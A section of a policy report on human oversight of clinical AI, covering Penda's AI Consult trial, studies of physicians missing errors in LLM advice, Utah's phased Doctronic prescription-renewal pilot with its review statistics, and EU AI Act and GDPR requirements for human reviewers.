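*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. From January to April 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 of the visits studied, and 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main period, after a month in which staff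 got used to the system. The approximate error rates are this report's own calculations from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
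| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The effect on patients is less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size reliably.

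The physicians also rated each visit only from its record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may come from clinicians documenting more of the questions they would have asked anyway. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

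Visits also took longer with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool averted one treatment error in about every 14 visits, so averting each one took very roughly 48 extra minutes of clinician time, although that time also prevented other kinds of errors.

### What changes when the clinician commits first

A physician who reviews an AMIE case has to search a finished text for faults without being told what they might be. The clinician at Penda has already questioned and examined the patient and written down her decision when a red alert points to a particular problem with it, so she can check the alert against what she knows about the patient. If the software misses something, she still has her own assessment, whereas a physician who starts from a draft may have no earlier opinion to help them notice an omission. Germany's safety net in breast screening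 also has the clinician decide before the software raises an objection.

Committing first also leaves a record of disagreements. Penda ran the program silently for the clinicians without access, so it could count how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, both rates were 35% to 40%, which means clinicians with access often did not see the alerts or did not act on them. Penda made the program faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The rate then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

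Over the same months, the share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, but some may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Researchers could find out by withdrawing the tool for a while, as the Polish colonoscopy study in effect did.

The order doesn't remove complacency. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would come. Clinicians may easily read the tick as approval, but the physician raters found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits where the last response on treatment was green. Clinicians also get feedback on the history before they choose a diagnosis, so only their first entry is entirely their own.

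A second opinion can also come too late to be useful if the clinician has already committed to a plan. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had often explained her plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. The check works best after she has decided on a plan but before she has told the patient.

The studies at Penda and Google differ in staff, patients, software and measures, so their results can't show which order is safer. Finding out would take a trial that gives physicians the same cases and the same model, and randomizes whether they write their own assessment before or after seeing the draft.

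### Physicians with flawed advice

Two experiments tested more directly whether physicians catch a language model's mistakes. In Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to reject. Half of them got correct advice throughout, while the others got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The trial's registry entry, copied in Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, lists 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan and trained in using such a model, but the trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

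Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, according to AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation. The newsletter reports a reduction of 14 percentage points, presumably after statistical adjustment, since the raw difference is 11.6. The gap was 18.3 points for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If accuracy in the other half was unaffected, accuracy in the cases with errors was about 23 points lower than with correct advice.

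AI-Rx describes the gap as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had AI. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no unaided group, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better on their own. It does show that training and the freedom to refuse the advice were not enough to protect doctors from the errors.

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to signing. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design: 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 messages from patients, with an AI-generated draft reply to each. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports the results:

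- Between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts went out with no edits at all.
- For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately.
- Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload.

Only 5 to 7 of 20 physicians (25% to 35%) therefore dealt properly with any given error. That is worse than the 50% assumed for one-click approval in the earlier error-trapping example. The first two figures also imply that at least four physicians edited each flawed draft without removing the error. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful.

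This was a small simulation, and the errors were far more frequent than a hospital would accept in a working product. Physicians might read more carefully when the patient is real and someone they know. But they would also have less time and see errors less often, and both encourage complacency.

### One text, three stages

The 2000 model assumes that a designer can separate facts, analysis and recommendation. A generated reply can combine all three in one sentence. In an invented example, a patient writes that she has had a cough for three weeks, has lost weight and would like something to help her sleep. The draft reply reads, "Since your cough is probably left over from a cold, try honey before bed and contact us if it lasts another two weeks." It selects a fact, interprets it and recommends an action, but omits the weight loss. The sentence sounds reasonable, so the physician can find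 the fault only by comparing the reply with the patient's message or remembering what the message said.

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. A physician may recognise a wrong dose on the page, but a missing symptom leaves no visible gap, and the rest of the text is written as if the patient didn't have it. In one of the AMIE cases, the software missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then used the absence of that pain as a reason to consider an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer who read only this reasoning could find it sound.

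The profile's four stages may be separate in the software or in a designer's diagram but not in what the reviewer sees. The level assigned to each stage then describes how much the machine does, but not whether a person can check one stage without relying on another.

The SOAP note restores some of the separation between stages. Its subjective and objective parts correspond roughly to acquisition, the assessment to analysis and the plan to the decision. Guardrailed AMIE writes them in that order and has to enter "N/A" under any heading the transcript doesn't cover, such as allergies, so the physician can see that information is missing. But "N/A" marks only empty headings, so if the patient mentions two allergies and the note lists one, nothing marks the omission. The later parts also build on the earlier ones, so an omission in the history can carry through to the plan and the message.

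### Raw data and the time to read them

Parasuraman and colleagues accept a high level of information automation if the human can still see the raw data. Guardrailed AMIE nominally meets this condition because the full transcript is on the screen. But the transcript takes the longest to read, and a physician who studies all of it may lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

The next table is illustrative. It assumes 100 notes, 10 of which leave out something important that the patient said.

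| What the physician reads | Minutes per case | Omissions caught | Extra time per additional omission caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note only | 4 | 2 | – |
| Note, and the transcript where something seems doubtful | 6 | 5 | 67 minutes |
| Note and full transcript | 11 | 8 | 167 minutes |

As with entering doses by hand, whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error could do. If a clinic required physicians to read the full transcript even for questions about hay fever, they would probably scroll through without reading. The extra reading also doesn't help with questions the software never asked. AMIE covered about 64% of the listed warning symptoms. Even good clinicians would not ask about all of them, but a reviewer can't tell from the note whether the software had a good reason to leave one out.

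Evidence from patient messages suggests that the time saved is small even without such thorough checks. In a study by Garcia and colleagues, reported in Physician's Weekly, 162 clinicians had access to AI-generated drafts and used them for 20% of replies on average. The time they spent reading, writing and replying did not change, although they felt better about the work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. A clinic that expects to save a lot of time may therefore be relying on physicians not to check the drafts.

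The 2000 advice to provide access to raw data is still right, but that access is a weak safeguard unless the screen makes checking quick. A link from each statement in the note to the matching line of the transcript would let a physician verify a doubtful claim in seconds. Links would not expose omissions, because a missing statement has no link. To expose those, the screen could list the warning symptoms for the patient's complaint and mark each one as present, absent or not asked.

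The screen could also hide the assessment and plan until the physician has read the patient's account and entered a provisional diagnosis. AMIE's workflow would then follow the same order as Penda's, but it would save less time, so a clinic might reserve this step for complaints such as chest pain. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describe the aim as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the model's recommendation. This is difficult because the physician seldom knows in advance which recommendation is inaccurate, and fluent text gives her few clues.

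A clinic can measure how well its physicians check drafts by adapting Biro's design. It would give them realistic test cases, plant errors and omissions in some of the drafts, and count how many the physicians correct. A clinic should know this number before it reduces review, as Utah's prescription pilots do in phases, because removing a reviewer who catches 90% of errors lets through many more than removing one who catches 30%.

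## Utah's prescription pilots: lowering oversight in phases

Utah is testing whether physicians can reduce their review of an AI system's decisions as evidence about it accumulates. Software from Doctronic, a telehealth company, interviews patients seeking a prescription renewal and decides whether to grant it. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, physicians check each renewal afterwards, and in the third they check only a small share. Each phase lasts for hundreds of patients, whereas shifts in adaptive automation happen within minutes.

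The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025. For twelve months the division will not enforce certain state licensing rules against Doctronic, but federal device law still applies.

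### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

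A patient first proves her identity through an outside service, then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches. It also queries Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician. Otherwise it asks her why she takes the drug and whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due. Then it applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or escalates the case to a physician.

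The software must also escalate when answers conflict, when a case is too complex, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can send any renewal back to a physician. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets only an email address for technical support. Like the Thai patients whose photographs couldn't be graded, she still has a medical problem after failing a technical check.

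Most of the clinical information comes from the patient. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that the software, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure her blood pressure. This matters for a drug like amlodipine because high blood pressure seldom causes symptoms, so a patient who has it may honestly report that she feels fine.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether prescription renewals should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. It compared the pilot with ordinary practice, in which renewals often get limited individual review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

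### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement instead sets the threshold at the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take.

The state has since changed the rule. As of October 2026, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions and with the office's approval. Becker's figure matches the amended agreement but was wrong for the one originally signed.

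Under the amendment, if the "groups" are the agreement's nine drug classes, physicians have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the software may issue renewals in all of them without prior approval. Only five of the 192 entries on the drug list are blood thinners. If, for illustration, requests were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 patients would have been renewing one of these. Under the original rule, the software could then have begun sending blood thinner renewals straight to pharmacies.

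Some of the problem remains because the clot-prevention class includes both aspirin and apixaban. A company could reach 250 mostly with aspirin, which would be poor evidence about apixaban because apixaban's dose can depend on age, weight and kidney function.

### The three phases on the ten-level scale

The coding below is this report's own, and the phase sizes are those in the signed agreement.

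| Phase | What physicians review | Level of the decision to renew |
|---|---|---|
| One: first 250 patients | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy | 5 |
| Two: next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | 7 |
| Three: from then on | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | No single level |

Under the agreement, physicians review all cases in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases.

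Phase one is pre-approval, and phase two is retrospective review, in which the patient may already have the pills when a physician opens the case. The sooner the review happens, the more it protects the patient. A physician who finds a mistake the same afternoon may be able to stop the pharmacy from dispensing, while one who finds it a week later has to reach a patient who has taken seven doses. The agreement sets no deadline for the review.

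Phase three, sampled review, does not fit a single level of the scale, and assigning it one would hide the fact that no physician ever sees most of the renewals. Renewals in the sample are at level 7, since a physician learns of them afterwards. The other 90% to 95% are closer to level 8, because the software logs every decision and a physician could look one up but has no particular reason to. Doctronic also runs a monitoring program that checks all conversations and alerts physicians to high-risk cases, which resembles level 9, where the computer's own rules determine what people hear about.

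A pharmacist sees each prescription, labeled as coming from an AI system. But the agreement doesn't provide for sending pharmacists the interview, so they can spot an odd dose more easily than a symptom the patient mentioned.

Every renewal also carries a licensed physician's name. The state agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber when they rely on the software and have no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, the physician named on the label is therefore accountable for the prescription but has probably not read the case.

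### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations warranted.

| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
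| Renew | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Physicians and the AI agreed in about 85% of cases overall. The nine escalations that physicians found too cautious might make a patient wait longer for a drug she could safely have had, but the six disputed renewals could have harmed someone in a later phase. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information in those six cases, such as a laboratory result.

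A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and in most cases disagreed with the first one's request for more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. This procedure could only raise the figure, because the second physician reviewed only the first one's objections. A fair estimate would also need second opinions on a random sample of approvals, because the second physician might object to some of them.

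Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* confirms that the reviewers were the company's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. In a hypothetical sample of 250 requests, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would be roughly 86% to 94%. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation and third-party validation of the company's data.

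The low severity of the disagreements is somewhat reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the company rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

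### The medical board objects

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the software went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signatories argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment because the dose may need adjusting, a new drug may interact with the old one, and a patient who keeps renewing without a check can spend months or years on treatment that no longer suits them.

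The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two agencies wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

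The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension better than it answers the clinical objection. Physician review of every case is a good defence of phase one, but the pilot is meant to test whether that review can stop. The American College of Physicians was concerned about renewals being approved without a physician's review at the time.

The board also describes a more demanding refill process than much of current practice. As Doctronic pointed out in its proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Software that asks about side effects every 90 days may be more thorough than a busy office that approves requests from a list. Refusing or delaying a renewal also carries risk, because a patient could run out of a blood-pressure drug. The pilot would have to compare the risks of renewing and of not renewing with those in ordinary care. At three months,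 the office had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

The board has since formed a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its twelve-month term ends in October 2026. According to the state's October FAQ, the pilot will not renew automatically, and the office will decide whether to continue it.

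### Acne, and two more refill pilots

Utah has also authorised refill pilots by August AI and Legion Health. As in Doctronic's pilot, the software may only refill prescriptions a physician has already ordered, and a physician reviews each refill in the first phase. August AI may advance only after it meets the benchmarks in its own agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce lists Legion's benchmarks as over 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000.

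Nolla Health's software has a wider task. It may diagnose mild acne and start treatment, but only with low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin. It must stop or escalate if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state calls these exclusions "hard stops". In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to move to the next stage only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops.

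| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew drugs for chronic conditions | Refill existing prescriptions | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Pre-approval | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per group | 250 requests | "Hundreds of cases", two physicians each |
| Agreement needed to advance | No number in the signed agreement | Over 98% | At least 95% |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Weekly |
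| Final sample | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Of the two pilots that set numerical thresholds, Nolla has the lower one. This could be justified because a poor choice of acne cream does little lasting damage, and physicians may reasonably prefer different creams. The ban on missed hard stops covers the most serious errors, such as treating a pregnant patient.

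Doctronic's agreement specifies what the company must measure but sets no passing thresholds. Doctronic's 91% would miss both other companies' thresholds, while the 97% reached after a second opinion would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. Someone therefore has to decide which figure counts before the company has results to defend.

### How easily a system clears the bar

A short run of cases can make a system look better than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a system agrees with physicians 93% of the time in the long run, and the state requires 95 agreements in 100 cases. The system passes if it has five disagreements or fewer. If cases are independent, the probability is

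P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases are the disagreements. The result is 29%, so a system that falls short of the standard would pass more than one time in four. A system with 97% true agreement would fail about 8% of the time.

More cases make the test more reliable. If the passing score stays at 95%, the weaker system passes about 10% of the time with 300 cases and less than 1% of the time with 1,000.

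Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing. If the company could try again with the next hundred cases whenever it failed, the 93% system would have a 50% chance of passing by the second attempt and 64% by the third. "Hundreds of cases" is therefore too vague a stopping point. An agreement should set the number beforehand and count every case, including those from before the system improved, unless the company starts again with a new version.

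### What a monthly sample can find

Sampled review is also weak at finding rare errors, as in retinal screening. The chance that a sample contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − error rate)ⁿ,

where n is the number of cases reviewed. With an illustrative error rate of 1% and 50 reviewed cases, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. About three months in five would look perfect.

| True error rate | 50 cases reviewed | 100 cases | 300 cases |
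|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.3% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 25.9% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises half, the 39.5% falls to 22%.

Fifty cases is a 10% sample of 500 renewals. At a 1% error rate, about five of the 500 patients would get a wrong renewal, and the sample would include 0.5 of these errors on average. Sampled review happens after the prescriptions have gone out, which is too late to protect those patients, so it can only help the state decide whether to let the software continue. It is also a slow way to inform that decision. If the error rate tripled to 3%, the following month's sample would still have a 22% chance of containing no errors. Over a year, 600 reviewed cases would almost certainly reveal errors at either rate, but several thousand people would have had renewals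 by then.

How much a clean record shows also depends on the number of cases reviewed. If physicians found no serious error among the first 1,250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 420 (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would include about 240 serious errors.

The physicians' time would do more good if the share of renewals they reviewed depended on the drug. With 50 reviews a month, if 30 renewals were for blood thinners, Doctronic could check all of those and a random 20 of the rest. It would learn less about allergy tablets but catch more of the mistakes that could cause a haemorrhage. The company would have to report the two groups separately, because a combined error rate would no longer describe the service as a whole.

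### Does agreement mean safety?

Measuring agreement is practical because physicians can judge a renewal the same day, while the harm from a poor one may take months to appear, often in another clinic. Serious harm from routine refills is also too rare to show up in a few hundred cases. But agreement can be high for reasons unrelated to safety.

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software never asked about dizziness, it and the physician may agree that the drug suits a patient who keeps falling. Reviewers of AMIE's notes faced the same difficulty. Finding such errors would require having a clinician who hasn't seen the software's questions interview some patients separately, or at least checking the software's information against those patients' health records.

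Inattentive reviewers can also raise the measured agreement. In a hypothetical set of 250 recommended renewals, 10 are wrong, and the physicians accept all the correct ones. If they catch nine of the wrong ones, agreement is 96.4%, and the software misses Legion's bar of over 98%. If they catch only three, agreement is 98.8%, and the software passes. Catching three in ten is realistic, judging by how Biro's physicians handled flawed draft messages. A high bar therefore rewards a company whose reviewers approve renewals without checking them, particularly if it also employs those reviewers.

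According to the state's slides, physicians agree with Doctronic's software about as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it limits what agreement can measure. If two competent physicians differ on one renewal in ten, software can't agree with both of them 98% of the time unless the cases are unusually easy or the physicians defer to it. If agreement exceeds the rate between independent physicians, the state should check whether physicians are deferring to the software before counting the increase as progress.

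Nolla's two independent reviewers are a partial safeguard, because the software's diagnosis can influence both if they see it first. One of them should therefore choose a treatment before seeing it. The state could also test reviewers with planted errors, as Biro did. In phase one, it could plant them among real cases, as long as someone blocks the planted prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy.

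### Moving back a phase

Utah requires automatic downgrading in the two pilots that deliver new treatment, Nolla and a physical therapy service called Expect Fitness. Each company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the software's independent operation and returns the service to full physician review.

Doctronic's signed agreement doesn't define a way back to phase one. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for further reports and a plan to fix the problem. It can also cancel the agreement at any time. Cancelling would cut off every patient who relies on the service, so officials might reasonably hesitate to do so over a worrying but unproven rise in errors. They could act on weaker evidence if the agreement let them return the service to phase one.

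Severe events alone are a poor trigger for returning refill software to full review. A patient whose kidneys deteriorate on an unsuitable drug may go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic, and the company has to report only the harms it becomes aware of. A trigger based on review results would react sooner but would also produce false alarms. Suppose the state accepts a 1% error rate, and the service returns to full review whenever a monthly sample of 50 contains two or more errors. If the true rate is 1%, this would still happen in about 9% of months, with a two-in-three chance of at least one unnecessary return to full review in a year. If the rate rose to 3%, the rule would have only a 44% chance of detecting the problem in the first month. A larger sample would improve both figures. It would take less work to keep the sample at 50, review another 200 cases immediately after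 finding two errors, and return to full review only if those cases confirm the problem.

Some software changes should prompt a return to closer oversight before anyone finds an error. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. This could help patients, but reviews of earlier cases would no longer show how the current software performs. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first. A sensible rule would return the affected drug group to pre-approval after any change to how the software makes decisions, and keep oversight of the other groups the same.

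Two proposals would turn these phases into a more general system of graduated authority. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in Health Affairs that AI needs a licensing framework. The state's slides include a similar idea among several long-term models under consideration. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor the software during a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards from then on.

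The comparison with a medical residency supports granting authority by task, as supervisors do when they let a trainee close a wound alone but not yet open an abdomen. It works less well for errors and updates. A resident who misunderstands a drug harms her own patients until a colleague notices, whereas software makes the same mistake in every clinic on the same day. An update can also change software overnight in a way that a resident doesn't change. A licence for software would therefore have to cover a particular version, and the regulator would need a way to suspend it everywhere at once.

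Automatic downgrading also depends on having enough physicians. If, for illustration, a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and each takes three minutes to review, full review needs 500 hours of physicians' time, compared with 50 hours for a 10% sample. Any company that has dismissed its reviewers by phase three would face a shortage. It would have to make patients wait for their drugs or hurry its remaining physicians when the software is least trustworthy. The state could require each company to keep reviewers on call, or cap renewals at the number its physicians could review if the service returned to phase one.

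## What EU and US rules require of the human reviewer

Utah defines the reviewer's task separately for each company, and its waivers apply only to state law. The European Union and the US federal government have general rules. The EU's AI Act lists what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. In the US, some decision-support software is exempt from medical device regulation if a clinician can independently check the basis for its recommendations.

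### Five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that makes the system, and the deployer, which in medicine is usually a hospital or clinic. Article 14 mainly covers design, requiring the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to set up, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

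The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column is this report's addition.

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | What a designer using the 2000 model would ask |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Will she still be monitoring after several hundred correct outputs? |
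| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Does being aware of it help her catch more errors? |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Can she see the raw data, and does she know the patient's current state? |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Has she practised enough to have an answer of her own? |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Will she notice in time that it needs stopping? |

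The power to reverse an output is of little use at level 7 if nobody can undo the action. Stopping a system safely can also require more than a stop button. If a pump stops delivering an anaesthetic, the patient may wake, and a breast screening programme that switches off its software needs enough radiologists to return to double reading.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the consequences of naming it in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, which is a much weaker duty than reducing it. The evidence that awareness protects anyone is poor, and training was not enough to protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from wrong advice. A provider could plausibly meet item (b) with a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course.

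Article 14 also sets no limit on automation and doesn't require a person to approve each output. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, a use outside medicine, where at least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. There is no such rule for a diagnosis, so retrospective or sampled review could satisfy the Article if it is effective. Such review is sometimes the safer choice. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter for regulatory specialists, gives the example of a robot for eye surgery whose user may be unable to judge and react well enough in real time. It recommends continuous oversight and periodic retrospective review instead. Under the 2000 model, high automation is likewise acceptable when a human could not respond in time.

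### What the hospital owes the reviewer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This requirement would be hard to apply to Duke's sepsis programme, where the nurse watched the scores and the attending physician had the authority. A European hospital with the same arrangement would have to explain which of the two was the overseer, or how they had all five abilities between them.

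A clinician short of time would rely on the Act's requirement of necessary "support", but the Act sets no minimum time for it. Suppose a physician has 60 AI drafts to check each day and a proper check takes four minutes, so she needs four hours. If the hospital gives her one hour, she has one minute per draft, and it is hard to see how that counts as the necessary support.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and make sure any input data the hospital controls are relevant and representative. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for retinal screening, because patients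 return only once a year.

### Which medical AI counts, and from when

A medical AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support. It excludes some of the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers certify themselves. It also excludes functions that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

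Hospitals do not yet have to meet any of these duties for such devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the package as Regulation 2026/1744. High-risk systems in the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, such as employment and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for hospitals, still gives August 2026 as the deadline, which the Omnibus has superseded.

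Some devices may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when those rules start to apply. These systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hospital could therefore run two similar mammography programs in 2029 and have Article 26 duties for only one of them.

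The rules could change again before 2028. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the high-risk requirements to reach manufacturers only through medical device law, but the Omnibus didn't include this change. The European Commission had already proposed a similar change in December 2025, as part of its revision of device law. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent under that proposal. How much of Article 14 would still apply to them depends on the final text.

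### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but such a decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

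Lawyers disagree about how much a clinician must do before a decision stops being solely automated. On the narrowest reading, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies once the clinician makes the final decision, even if she always follows the software. The EU's data protection authorities reject this reading in their guidelines. They say human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

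A court ruling in December 2023 strengthened the broader reading. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) considers what the ruling could mean for medicine and proposes an interpretation that strengthens patients' rights. By analogy, a risk score could count as an automated decision if physicians nearly always act on it. The analogy is limited because a physician who examines the patient has her own evidence, while a loan officer may have little besides the score.

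A negative result from IDx-DR is the clearest candidate for Article 22, since no clinician takes part. Van Kolfschooten also describes diagnostic software that shows the original image to a professional only in borderline cases. Article 22 may then apply to some patients and not others, because a person decides the borderline cases and the software decides the rest. Drafts that a physician approves are the hardest to classify, because the signature looks the same whether the physician read the draft closely or not at all.

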